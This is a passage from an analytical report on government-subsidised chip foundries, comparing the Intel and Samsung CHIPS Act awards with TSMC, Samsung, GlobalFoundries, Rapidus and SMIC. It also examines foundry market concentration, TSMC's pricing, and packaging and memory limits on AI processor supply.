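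Samsung doesn't publish its foundry's profit or loss separately from its other logic-chip business, and outside estimates of the losses vary widely. This makes it harder to tell whether Tesla is paying a price that covers Samsung's costs. A company desperate to fill an empty fab might well accept less. Samsung can afford to sell below cost for longer than Intel can because of its memory profits, and it can pay for its next node without much help from any government.

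### The case that the rescue preserved competition

A company that stops developing leading-edge processes, as GlobalFoundries did in 2018, rarely starts again. Supporters of the Intel deal can therefore argue that its main benefit is to keep Intel available as a supplier, even if it wins few orders for some years. In July 2025 Intel was openly considering dropping its 14A node. The government's money and warrants came in August, SoftBank and Nvidia invested around the same time, and within a year Intel had committed to the node. Some of the buyers now talking to Intel might not have done so if it had seemed about to leave the market.

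A rival can also lower TSMC's prices without selling anything. Suppose Intel offers an equivalent wafer for $24,000, and redesigning the chip for Intel adds $2,000 a wafer. TSMC can then charge up to $26,000 before the customer switches. If Intel abandons the business, that limit disappears.

The benefit could be large relative to the cost. TSMC's revenue is running at about $160 billion a year. If a credible rival lowered its prices by 5%, buyers would save $8 billion a year. If the $8.9 billion raised the chance of such a rival by 20 percentage points, the expected saving would be $1.6 billion a year, and it would match the government's outlay in under six years. If the money raised the chance by only two points, that would take more than 50 years. (Buyers in other countries would receive part of the saving, while the government owns shares that may be worth more than it paid.)

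That example assumes the rival has room for new customers. In 2026 Intel was short of capacity for its own products, and a buyer can't credibly threaten to move to a full factory. TSMC's high gross margin suggests it is under little competitive pressure, though nobody knows what the margin would have been without Intel and Samsung. During a shortage, a rival may help buyers more by supplying extra wafers than by holding down the price.

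The timing doesn't show what saved 14A either. The boom in server processors gave Intel cash and products of its own to put on the node, and its filing mentions those products before outside customers. Intel quite possibly would have made the same commitment without a government stake. But without government support, it might have sold or closed the business before the boom arrived.

### The case that money could not buy customers or yield

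The opposing view is that the awards did not solve either company's problems. Intel delayed its Ohio project for lack of demand three months after its final award, and Samsung had a half-finished fab and no customers seven months after its own. Samsung has struggled with yield for years, despite ample money and the same lithography machines as TSMC. Customers came when TSMC had no spare capacity and AI demand was rising fast. On this view, any second supplier exists because of the shortage and may disappear when the shortage ends.

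This argument about construction grants is persuasive, but it rests on early results. Wei estimates that a new node takes five to seven years, and Intel had received only about $2.2 billion of its factory award before August 2025. Much of the engineering for 18A came before any of that money, so the process is not evidence for or against the award. The grants also helped to put fabs in the United States, where tariffs and politics now make capacity more attractive. Samsung, for example, had a factory to offer in Texas when Tesla wanted one there.

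The US government, Intel's largest shareholder, also sets tariffs and grants export licences that many chip designers need. A designer might therefore order from Intel partly to please the government. Such an order would give Intel production volume to learn from, but it would be weaker evidence about Intel's yield and prices than an order from a company with nothing to gain from the government.

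### Evidence that could decide between them

If the rescue mattered, Intel's internal plans from before August 2025 should show that, without the money, it expected to drop 14A or sell the foundry. The forecasts Intel gave Commerce for its original six projects would help only partly, because they predate the 14A warning. Board papers from mid-2025 would be more useful. If they show that Intel would have continued anyway, the government bought some shares at a good price but had little effect on competition.

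Researchers would need TSMC's contract prices to test whether it was under any pressure. They could compare customers that had a realistic alternative, such as Tesla, with similar customers that did not, before and after Intel committed to 14A. If the first group got lower prices, earlier delivery or more wafers, the threat of a rival was putting pressure on TSMC. An industry-wide average price can't show this, because strong demand could push it up while the rival was holding it down.

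The figure to watch for Intel's foundry is outside revenue from leading-edge wafers, excluding Altera and packaging. It was at most $112 million in the second quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first Arizona fab alone brings in roughly $1.2 billion a quarter, by the earlier estimate. Politics or publicity could not easily explain growth towards a billion dollars a quarter together with a published yield for a die of known size. Nor could they easily explain customers returning for the next node after TSMC has capacity to spare.

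Tesla may already have the best evidence. If TSMC and Samsung both make its AI5 chip as planned, Tesla can compare how many working chips it gets from each foundry and what each chip costs. It may never publish the numbers, but how it divides later orders between the two would be a good indication of how they compare.

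## Subsidised chipmakers in other countries

The CHIPS Act awards are only a few years old, but other governments have been paying for chip factories since the 1970s, long enough for some of the companies to have succeeded or given up. The table shows who supported the main companies, where their technology came from, who bought their chips, and whether they became independent suppliers at the leading edge.

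| Company or plant | Main public support | Source of technology | Customers | Independent leading-edge supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, from 1987 | $100 million and the know-how of a public laboratory | RCA, Philips | Philips, then chip designers worldwide | Yes |
| Samsung, from the early 1980s | Cheap credit, public research, a protected home market | Micron and other foreign companies | Computer makers | Yes in memory, partly in processors |
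| GlobalFoundries, from 2009 | Abu Dhabi's ownership, over $1 billion from New York State | AMD, IBM, Samsung | Mainly AMD | Close to it until 2018 |
| TSMC in Kumamoto, Japan | Up to about 1.2 trillion yen | TSMC | Sony and the car industry | No, part of TSMC |
| Rapidus, from 2022 | 2.6 trillion yen by June 2026 | IBM | None in volume | Not yet |
| TSMC in Dresden, Germany | €5 billion | TSMC | Bosch, Infineon, NXP | No, part of TSMC and on older nodes |
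| Intel in Magdeburg, Germany | €9.9 billion offered | Intel | None announced | No, cancelled in 2025 |
| SMIC, from 2000 | State investment funds, tax relief, subsidies | Foreign licences, machines and engineers | Huawei and other Chinese companies | Only for Chinese buyers, and some years behind |

### TSMC and Samsung

Taiwan's government first took on the risk itself. In 1976 a public research institute licensed a process from RCA, an American electronics company, and sent engineers to RCA's plants to learn it. They then built a pilot plant in Taiwan and spent a decade moving it closer to the leading edge. Goldberg and colleagues recount that the government passed the technology to private industry through licences and spin-off companies, and attracted other firms with cheap loans, tax breaks and low-cost land. One spin-off, United Microelectronics (UMC), was founded in 1980, and TSMC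 followed in 1987.

Taiwan's government provided $100 million to help TSMC build a foundry, according to *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024). Philips, the Dutch electronics company, bought just over a quarter of the shares, contributed technology and patents, and had some of its own chips made there. TSMC therefore started with a working process, trained engineers and a customer. Bown and Wang say a leading-edge fab now costs more than $20 billion, so $100 million would pay for about half a percent of one.

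TSMC also had no established rival, because no other company specialised in making chips that others had designed. Designers without a fab had to use spare capacity at chipmakers that often competed with them, so they had reason to try TSMC even though its process was about two generations behind. TSMC made older generations of chips for years and took a clear lead over Intel only with its 7nm process in 2018, three decades after it opened. A company trying to repeat TSMC's success today has to win over designers who already have a good foundry.

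UMC's history suggests that the subsidy explains only part of TSMC's success. UMC came out of the same laboratory seven years before TSMC, had the same government's support, and became a foundry in the 1990s. In 2018 it stopped developing leading-edge processes because of the cost.

South Korea supported existing large companies. Its economic plan for 1977–81 named semiconductors as a strategic product, when income per person was $459, about the same as Guatemala's. The state protected the home market, built an industrial estate for chip and computer makers, and paid for most of the country's semiconductor research through the 1980s. Samsung also received subsidised credit.

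Korea's chip technology also came from abroad. Samsung licensed memory designs from Micron in the early 1980s. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study that lists 22 alliances between Korea's three chipmaking conglomerates and foreign companies in 1983–85 alone. Each of the three also gained engineers and patents by buying American firms.

Samsung started with memory, where switching suppliers is easy enough that a computer maker could buy cheaper Korean chips one month and return to its old supplier the next. It also benefited when Japan, under threat of American tariffs, agreed in 1986 to limit its chip exports. Bown and Wang argue that the resulting higher prices let companies elsewhere enter the market profitably. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999, and Taiwan's doubled to 9% in the ten years to 1999.

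Samsung became the largest maker of the main type of computer memory in the early 1990s, but it did not enter foundry work seriously until the 2000s, when it drew on money and skills from its memory business. It is the best example of a subsidy producing a lasting independent chipmaker. But having more suppliers does not guarantee lower prices. In 2004 and 2005, Samsung, its Korean rival Hynix and the German company Infineon pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices, and some of their executives went to prison.

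### GlobalFoundries

In 2009 AMD moved its factories into a new company, GlobalFoundries, backed mainly by a state-owned investment company from Abu Dhabi. The new owners bought a Singaporean foundry, Chartered, and in 2015 took over IBM's chip factories. New York State contributed more than $1 billion in grants and tax incentives to a new fab in Malta, north of Albany.

Few would-be rivals have started with as many advantages as GlobalFoundries. It had a rich and patient owner, experienced engineers, a working fab in Dresden and, from 2014, a licence for Samsung's 14nm process. AMD also had to buy most of its processor wafers from GlobalFoundries. In 2016 AMD agreed to pay $100 million, plus a fee on some wafers it bought elsewhere, for more freedom to use other foundries.

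In August 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up its 7nm process, although it had already begun installing EUV machines in Malta, New York. Abu Dhabi had reportedly invested more than $20 billion in the company by then. The process had not obviously failed, but the company decided that it could not sell enough 7nm wafers to pay for the capacity and then for later nodes.

A small foundry has fewer wafers over which to spread the cost of developing a node. If a node costs $4 billion to develop, that adds $2,000 per wafer for a foundry that sells two million wafers and $20,000 per wafer for one that sells 200,000. Neither a grant for a building nor one loyal customer of AMD's size at the time changes this.

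The decision also left customers needing another manufacturer. AMD moved its newest processors to TSMC. IBM, which had relied on GlobalFoundries to make its server processors, turned to Samsung and sued GlobalFoundries in 2021. IBM and GlobalFoundries settled in January 2025. Chip designers can take this example into account when they consider a new foundry today.

GlobalFoundries did better as an investment than as a rival to TSMC. It makes older kinds of chip for cars, phones and the military, and investors valued it at about $25 billion when it listed its shares in 2021. Abu Dhabi may well have got its money back, probably in part because GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips.

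### Japan's support for TSMC and Rapidus

Japan offers the clearest comparison because it is subsidising both TSMC and a new competitor to TSMC. The government offered up to 476 billion yen for TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto and up to 732 billion yen for the second, or about 1.2 trillion yen (nearly $8 billion) in total. TSMC owns most of the venture, and Sony, the car-parts maker Denso and Toyota hold small stakes. The first fab makes 12nm to 28nm chips for products such as cameras and cars. It reached volume production at the end of 2024, less than three years after construction started. TSMC planned to make 6nm chips at the second fab but announced in February 2026 that it would make 3nm chips there instead.

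TSMC's Kumamoto site provides Japan with factories, suppliers and trained workers, and soon a node that can make AI processors, but it does not give anyone an alternative to TSMC.

Rapidus is supposed to become a Japanese rival to TSMC. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022, including Toyota, Denso and Sony, which have also invested in TSMC's plant in Japan. Rapidus plans to make 2nm chips on the northern island of Hokkaido, using technology from IBM. Before Rapidus was founded, the most advanced logic process in Japan was around 40nm, so the company is trying to skip several generations at once, which neither TSMC nor Samsung did when they started.

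The Japanese government is carrying nearly all of the risk in Rapidus. By June 2026 it had provided 2.6 trillion yen, about $16 billion, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). That is more than twice what it offered TSMC. Rapidus has raised 425 billion yen from shareholders, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). The government contributed 250 billion of that, so private shareholders have put in about 175 billion, or one yen for every 15 from the state.

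The industry ministry plans to buy another 400 billion yen of Rapidus shares by fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). It wants to make the company look solid enough for commercial lenders. Rapidus intends to borrow about 2 trillion yen from banks and list its shares in 2031, as 권 (2026) reported in October in *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*. If all this money arrives, Rapidus will have received about 5.2 trillion yen ($33 billion), a little over half of TSMC's capital budget for 2026 alone.

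It is very unlikely that private investors would have built Rapidus's fab without the government, given how little they have risked even with its help. The main question about TSMC's Arizona fabs is whether they would have been built without subsidies, but for Rapidus it is whether the fab will work and who will use it.

Rapidus has met some of its early targets. EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) gives April 2025 as the start of its pilot line, and the company had a working 2nm transistor a few months later. But *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) described trouble in November with the next step, combining transistors into SRAM, the memory cells that hold data inside a processor. These cells pack transistors very tightly, and a processor contains hundreds of millions of the cells, so a foundry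 that can't make them reliably can't make an AI chip.

On 3 December 2026 Rapidus postponed its most advanced products. The delay concerns the design kit, the rules and models that chip designers use to see what the foundry's process can do. Rapidus had planned one kit for everyone, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), but will now introduce its products in stages. Chips for uses such as cars and robots are still due between October 2027 and March 2028. The version for AI data centres will go into production in the year starting in April 2028, or later.

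Rapidus attributes its shipment delay to AI making customers more demanding. Global Times' *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, adds that Rapidus has struggled with stable production and that its memory cells are well behind schedule. Both accounts can be true, since existing weaknesses matter more when customers ask for more performance. TSMC's A14 is due in 2028, so Rapidus' AI process would arrive about when TSMC's best customers begin to leave 2nm.

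Rapidus also lacks orders. In July, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that the company had 60 potential customers but that none had committed to volume production. In October, Rapidus announced partnerships with 17 firms that will help customers design chips, including the American software maker Synopsys. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital, said the partnerships were "not yet evidence of commercial traction" in *Analysis-Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026).

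An executive at one potential customer told Okasaka and Nussey that the company is hesitant because it already uses TSMC and fears that it could not go back if Rapidus failed. Even without any threat from TSMC, a customer that gives up its place when TSMC's fabs are full may have to wait a long time for another. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks this limited capacity also gives Rapidus an opening, because about a fifth of the market consists of buyers that TSMC treats as a low priority or whose orders are small. Those buyers could keep a modest fab busy, but many small orders are more work for a foundry than a few big ones, and each new design has its own yield problems.

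Price is the other attraction. Rapidus expects to charge about $20,000 for a 2nm wafer, according to *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026). Trade reports have put TSMC's price at around $30,000. With a discount of a third, a buyer pays the same for each working chip if Rapidus' yield is two-thirds of TSMC's. In the textbook yield formula, how many extra defects that allows depends on the size of the chip:

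extra defects per square centimetre = ln(1.5) ÷ (area of the chip)

If TSMC has 0.1 defects per square centimetre, Rapidus could have about 0.5 and still match TSMC on the cost of a chip of 1 square centimetre, but only 0.15 for an AI die of 8 square centimetres. The discount offsets eight times as many extra defects per square centimetre on the smaller chip, so starting with chips for cars and robots makes commercial sense, whatever the reason for the delay.

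A Japanese official told Okasaka and Nussey that it would take ten years to know whether the project had succeeded. Rapidus already plans to make 1.4nm chips, so Japan may have to keep paying through at least one more generation of chips before it learns whether it has a second supplier.

### Europe

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 set out to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. Most of the money comes from national governments, which may subsidise a plant if it is the first of its kind in Europe, even if its process has been running in Taiwan for a decade.

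Germany is paying €5 billion of the just over €10 billion cost of TSMC's plant in Dresden. TSMC owns 70% of the venture, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which sell chips to carmakers and factories, own 10% each. The plant will make 12nm to 28nm chips from about the end of 2027, with a planned capacity of 40,000 wafers a month. It is unlikely to lack orders because its customers are also shareholders. But it will not make AI processors, and its technology and management come from TSMC.

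Intel's planned fabs in Magdeburg would have come much closer to creating a second supplier. In 2023 the German government offered €9.9 billion towards an investment of about €30 billion in leading-edge production. Intel put the project on hold in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, when it was short of cash and orders. Germany had not paid out the subsidy, so taxpayers lost little. The offer would have covered about a third of the cost, a larger share than most CHIPS Act grants, but it wasn't enough to make up for Intel's lack of customers.

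In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, concluded that Europe was very unlikely to reach the 20% target. It cited a July 2024 forecast by the European Commission that the share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. Intel put Magdeburg on hold after that forecast, so even 11.7% may be too high. The auditors also found that the Commission controlled only €4.5 billion of the €86 billion that the Act was expected to bring in by 2030. TSMC now invests about €4.5 billion every month. A few large companies account for so much of the plan that a single cancellation can change Europe's overall result.

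In September 2025, all 27 member states called for a second Chips Act, and the Commission included one in its 2026 work programme. A larger budget alone would not solve the problem that Magdeburg exposed, because Europe has few companies that design leading-edge processors, and its carmakers get more use from the Dresden plant than they would from a 2nm fab.

### China's funds and SMIC

China began subsidising chipmaking in the 1960s, earlier than most countries, but had little success for decades. Its largest programme today is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, nearly $100 billion in all. Only part of this goes to foundries, and much of the rest goes to memory makers and equipment companies. Local governments also provide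 land, cash and their own investment funds, and since 2020 the most advanced fabs have been eligible for a ten-year exemption from corporate income tax.

An OECD study of the fund's early years, cited by Bown and Wang, found that two companies, the foundry SMIC and the conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, received government support worth more than 30% of their revenue. SMIC has survived, but Unigroup defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and had to restructure. Another venture, Hongxin in Wuhan, planned to spend 128 billion yuan on 14nm and 7nm production and hired a former research chief of TSMC to run it. It collapsed within about three years without making a chip.

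China's spending may still not be unusually high for a country of its size. Goldberg and colleagues found that its support was comparable to other countries' after adjusting for market size, but the policy database they used misses much of what Chinese local governments provide.

SMIC, too, began with foreign knowledge. Its founder, Richard Chang, had worked at Texas Instruments and run a Taiwanese foundry that TSMC bought, and he brought many engineers from Taiwan. SMIC licensed a 45nm process from IBM in 2007. It also settled trade-secret lawsuits with TSMC twice, paying $175 million in 2005 and $200 million plus a block of shares in 2009.

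SMIC's best process in production is developed from its 7nm technology. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study how they were made, found it in a Huawei phone in December 2025. The process fits more transistors into a given area than SMIC's earlier 7nm process, but fewer than the 5nm processes TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020. SMIC is therefore more than five years behind TSMC in transistor density, and further behind in cost.

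SMIC doesn't publish its yield, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of the dies for Huawei's main AI processor, the Ascend 910C, worked, up from 20% a year earlier. The yield has probably improved since then as SMIC has gained experience. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 910C processors and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range in 2026. At 64 large dies per wafer and a 40% yield, 1.6 million working dies would require 62,500 wafers, or about 5,200 a month.

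These are plans, and they overstate what SMIC can make because Huawei also had a large stock of TSMC dies. Huawei obtained them through intermediaries before TSMC stopped the shipments in late 2024, and TechInsights found such dies in Ascend 910C processors in 2025. Even if SMIC made the dies for all 600,000 processors a year, a single TSMC fab with 20,000 wafers a month could supply that many Blackwell processors in about two months, using the earlier yield example, and each Blackwell is several times as powerful.

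### How export controls affect SMIC

The United States and its allies have made SMIC's work much harder through export controls. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019. The United States restricted sales to SMIC in December 2020 and sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to all of China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits in 2023.

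SMIC can still print fine patterns with its older machines, but it needs several exposures for a layer that TSMC could print in one. Each exposure has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. The extra steps take machine time and give each chip more chances to fail. If 40 extra steps each ruin 0.5% of the chips, yield falls to 0.995^40, or 82%, of what it would have been without them. More machines can make up for the lost time, and China bought many before export controls tightened, but they don't prevent the extra failures. The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, whose supply may limit the number of finished AI processors more than SMIC's output does.

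The same policy has given SMIC the demand that GlobalFoundries and Intel's Magdeburg plant lacked. In 2019 Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer and accounted for 14% of its revenue. From September 2020 American rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's designs, which left SMIC as Huawei's only possible supplier of advanced processors. The rules of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI processors in China, so Huawei gained customers and had more orders to place with SMIC.

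SMIC doesn't have to cut its prices to make up for its low yield, because its customers have no other supplier. It can charge enough to stay in business, and every wafer gives its engineers more data on defects. Japanese chipmakers had a similar advantage in the 1970s, but Japan closed its own market, whereas foreign governments did much to close China's.

How much the controls help SMIC depends on what would have happened without them. China's leaders wanted a domestic supply of chips long before 2020 and could have told Huawei to buy from SMIC. They have reportedly used such pressure since, discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H200 processor after President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. But before 2020 Huawei chose TSMC to make its best designs, and the Chinese government let it. So the controls probably brought SMIC years of leading-edge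 orders that it would not otherwise have had, though they also denied it the machines to fill them well.

SMIC is not an alternative for most other buyers. Its advanced capacity is scarce even for Chinese companies, and an American designer would run into sanctions and pay more per chip.

### Does foreign technology explain the results?

Goldberg and colleagues found no chip industry outside the United States that had developed without substantial foreign technology. The cases in this section fit this finding, as does Japan's first rise as a chipmaker. From the 1950s, Japan's trade ministry decided which companies could license foreign technology, and it made the parties change 40% of the contracts in favour of the Japanese side. Siemens, in Germany, caught up in memory chips in the 1980s with a licence from Toshiba, and even the Soviet Union copied American chips.

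I would expect nothing else, though, given where the industry began.

The transistor and the integrated circuit are American inventions, so every other country had to start with imported knowledge. Today even American fabs depend on Dutch lithography machines. Access to foreign technology doesn't explain why some chipmakers succeeded and others failed. GlobalFoundries had licences and whole factories from AMD, IBM and Samsung but still dropped out of leading-edge manufacturing. Rapidus has IBM's 2nm process but no volume orders.

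The terms on which a country gets foreign technology may matter more. Goldberg and colleagues draw on work by the political scientist John Minnich, who argues that China lacked bargaining power until the 2010s. Most of the chips it imported went into products for export, so foreign chipmakers had little reason to share know-how in return for access to its home market. South Korea had more to offer in telephone equipment because the state was the buyer, and it got Ericsson and other suppliers to transfer technology and train Korean researchers in exchange for orders. By the time China's market was attractive enough for such deals, export controls were starting to rule them out.

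SMIC since 2020 is the closest thing to a test of what a chipmaker can do without foreign help. It has advanced from 14nm to nearly 5nm, further than many people expected. But it used foreign machines that it already had or could still buy, and engineers who had trained abroad, so it isn't an exception to the finding. A leading-edge chip made with Chinese lithography machines would come closer to being one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers, but that the machine had not yet made a working chip.

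Early customers seem to have mattered at least as much as technology. The American military bought 72% of all integrated circuits produced in 1965, according to a history that Goldberg and colleagues cite, and required its contractors to share what they learned. TSMC had Philips and SMIC has Huawei, but Rapidus and Magdeburg had no comparable customer. GlobalFoundries doesn't fit this pattern, because AMD's guaranteed orders kept it going for nine years but were too small to pay for the next node.

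There are too few cases to settle which of these things matters most, and they differ in almost everything, including the decade, the price of a fab, the starting point and relations with the United States. People also remember successes like TSMC and Samsung more than failures like Elpida, a Japanese memory maker that went bankrupt in 2012, three years after a government-backed rescue. A list of subsidised chipmakers drawn up in 1990 would have been longer, and nobody could have picked out TSMC as the future leader.

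Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. TSMC and UMC came out of the same laboratory and had the same government, but only TSMC stayed at the leading edge. In Japan, TSMC's second Kumamoto fab and Rapidus will both be trying to sell advanced chips in the late 2020s. The same government is subsidising both, and they have some of the same shareholders. If Sony, Toyota and Denso place large orders with Rapidus when they could have bought from Kumamoto, that will be better evidence that Rapidus is a second supplier than their investment in it.

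## Market shares, prices and orders for AI chips

TSMC's share of the foundry market has grown by 14 percentage points since the end of 2022, a few months after the CHIPS Act passed. A would-be second supplier is therefore further behind now than when the Act passed. This doesn't prove that the Act has failed, because many of the subsidised fabs haven't opened yet.

### Concentration since 2022

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, ranks foundries by revenue every quarter. Evertiq's *Total revenue for top 10 foundries slip 4.7% QoQ in 4Q22* reproduces its table for late 2022, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives more recent figures:

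| Foundry | Revenue, Q4 2022 ($ billion) | Share | Revenue, Q2 2026 ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 20.0 | 58.5% | 40.2 | 72.5% |
| Samsung | 5.4 | 15.8% | 3.3 | 5.9% |
| SMIC | 1.6 | 4.7% | 3.0 | 5.4% |
| UMC | 2.2 | 6.3% | 2.2 | 3.9% |
| GlobalFoundries | 2.1 | 6.2% | 1.8 | 3.2% |
| All others | 2.9 | 8.5% | 5.0 | 9.1% |

TSMC's revenue doubled, while the combined revenue of all other foundries rose from about $14 billion to $15 billion. Intel is not among the ten largest foundries. Its foundry took in $293 million from outside customers in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $432 million for the tenth-largest, a Taiwanese maker of older chips.

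Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares. A single company with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 10 × 10² = 1,000. For the two dates in the table, the index is:

Q4 2022: 58.5² + 15.8² + 6.3² + 6.2² + 4.7² + … ≈ 3,780

Q2 2026: 72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² + … ≈ 5,350

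The smaller foundries add only about ten points to the index in each case. Under American antitrust guidelines from 2023, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Most of the increase came with the AI boom. *Reshoring and Restoring* (Achilles, Peinert and Rangel, 2024), a paper for the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, gives an index of 3,621 for the third quarter of 2023, also calculated from TrendForce's data.

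Samsung's fall may be overstated, because TrendForce's 2026 figures exclude the division that designs Samsung's own chips and its 2022 figures may have counted Samsung differently. But even if Samsung's comparable revenue in late 2022 was only $3 billion, the index for that quarter would be about 4,200, so concentration has still risen considerably.

### TSMC's share of leading-edge chips

These figures cover all foundry work, including chips that manage power or drive displays. SMIC's recent growth came largely from parts for PCs and networking equipment, which don't add to the supply of AI processors.

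By a rough calculation, TSMC is far ahead of Samsung in sales of advanced chips. Processes of 7nm and below brought in 77% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $31 billion if the same share applies to all its revenue. Samsung's foundry earned $3.3 billion from all its processes. Even if all of that came from 7nm and below, TSMC would have about 90% of the two companies' advanced sales. Including everything Intel's foundry produced would lower TSMC's share to about 77%, but most of those wafers are for Intel itself, so outside designers can't order them.

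In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of the company's 2025 revenue of $122 billion. That is around $22 billion, more than Samsung's foundry earns in a year from all its chips.

Almost every major AI processor comes from TSMC:

| Designer | AI processor | Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell, Rubin | TSMC |
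| AMD | Instinct MI300, MI350 | TSMC |
| Google | TPU | TSMC |
| Amazon | Trainium | TSMC |
| Microsoft | Maia | TSMC |
| Meta | MTIA | TSMC |
| Intel | Gaudi 3 | TSMC |
| Tesla | AI5 (planned) | TSMC and Samsung |
| Tesla | AI6 (planned) | Samsung |
| Huawei | Ascend | SMIC, plus older dies from TSMC |

Even Intel had TSMC make its Gaudi 3 AI chip. A better process has not been enough to end this reliance on TSMC. Intel and Samsung both had 2nm-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those chips were Intel's own laptop processor and Samsung's own phone processor.

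### Do high prices show market power or scarcity?

TSMC does not publish its prices. Taiwanese newspapers reported in late 2025 that it would charge roughly 3–10% more for its most advanced processes in 2026, and TrendForce found that TSMC's average price per wafer rose again in the second quarter.

TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC (2025). A year later it was 66.4%, even though the start of 2nm production reduced it. Higher prices explain only part of the increase. If the cost of each wafer had stayed the same, a 3% price rise would have lifted the margin to 60.7%, and a 10% rise to 63.2%. The rest must have come from changes such as fuller fabs, lower costs and a shift towards more profitable chips.

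Prices can be high without a monopoly when buyers want more than all the sellers together can make. Semicon Leaders Asia's *TSMC Flags Severe Capacity Gap as AI Workloads Outpace Advanced-Node Supply* (2025) quotes Wei as calling TSMC's advanced capacity "about three times short" of demand. Ten months later, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026), he said the gap was still large and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow. Samsung, which has 5.9% of the market, also raised its prices for 5nm and newer processes in 2026. A company with so small a share has little power to set prices, so the increase points to scarcity.

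But TSMC was also very profitable before the shortage. Demand for chips slumped at the end of 2022, and TrendForce expected Samsung's advanced fabs to run at only about 60% of capacity through 2023. TSMC's gross margin for 2023 was still about 54%. Scarcity may largely explain the 12 points TSMC has gained since then, but not the original 54%, because Samsung had spare capacity at the time. TSMC must have had either much lower costs than Samsung or customers who were unwilling to leave.

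TSMC's finance chief told investors in January 2026 that its pricing would remain "strategic, not opportunistic", and gave rising costs as a reason for wanting a healthy return. If the shortage is as severe as Wei says, TSMC could charge far more and still sell every wafer. But very high prices would give customers a reason to pay to develop a rival, so holding back makes commercial sense. Moderate price rises are therefore poor evidence that TSMC faces competition.

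Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more explicitly on its October call. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of that call, Wei said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. He also said TSMC was discussing the use of Terafab, the chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX, but would have to operate any such plant itself. Under that arrangement, buyers would gain capacity but not the new competitor that the project might otherwise have produced.

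The two explanations will be easier to tell apart when the shortage ends. TSMC says it can achieve a gross margin of at least 56% "through the cycle", including in downturns. If it does so while Intel and Samsung have spare capacity, scarcity won't explain the margin.

### Packaging and memory

A second foundry would increase the supply of dies, but AI processors also need packaging and high-bandwidth memory. For Blackwell, with its two dies and eight memory stacks, the scarcest of the three sets the limit:

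finished processors = the smallest of (dies ÷ 2), (packages) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

Suppose TSMC makes enough dies for 288,000 processors a month, but there is only enough packaging and memory for 250,000. A new foundry then adds dies for another 129,000. Output stays at 250,000 unless packaging and memory both expand. Using all the dies would take another 167,000 packages and 1.3 million memory stacks a month.

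TSMC does not publish its CoWoS packaging capacity, but analysts expected it to grow from about 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to well over 100,000 by the end of 2026. In mid-2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that customers would need about a million CoWoS wafers in 2026. It expected Nvidia to take about 60% of them, Broadcom (which helps Google develop its TPUs) about 15%, and AMD about 11%. That would leave about 14% for everyone else, including any newcomer whose dies came from another foundry.

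AI processors are also getting larger, so each one uses more packaging capacity. Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and was developing versions 9 and 14 times that area. By area alone, a wafer can hold at most 16 packages of the current size or 5 of the largest, and the real numbers are lower because rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a round wafer. TSMC plans to spend 10–20% of its 2026 capital budget, or $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. It is also getting outside help with CoWoS, apparently from GlobalFoundries, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026).

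Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK hynix and Micron, had sold their entire 2026 output by the end of 2025. Some of this memory also competes with processors for foundry capacity, because each stack sits on a base die made with a logic process. TrendForce lists these base dies among the new orders at Samsung's foundry.

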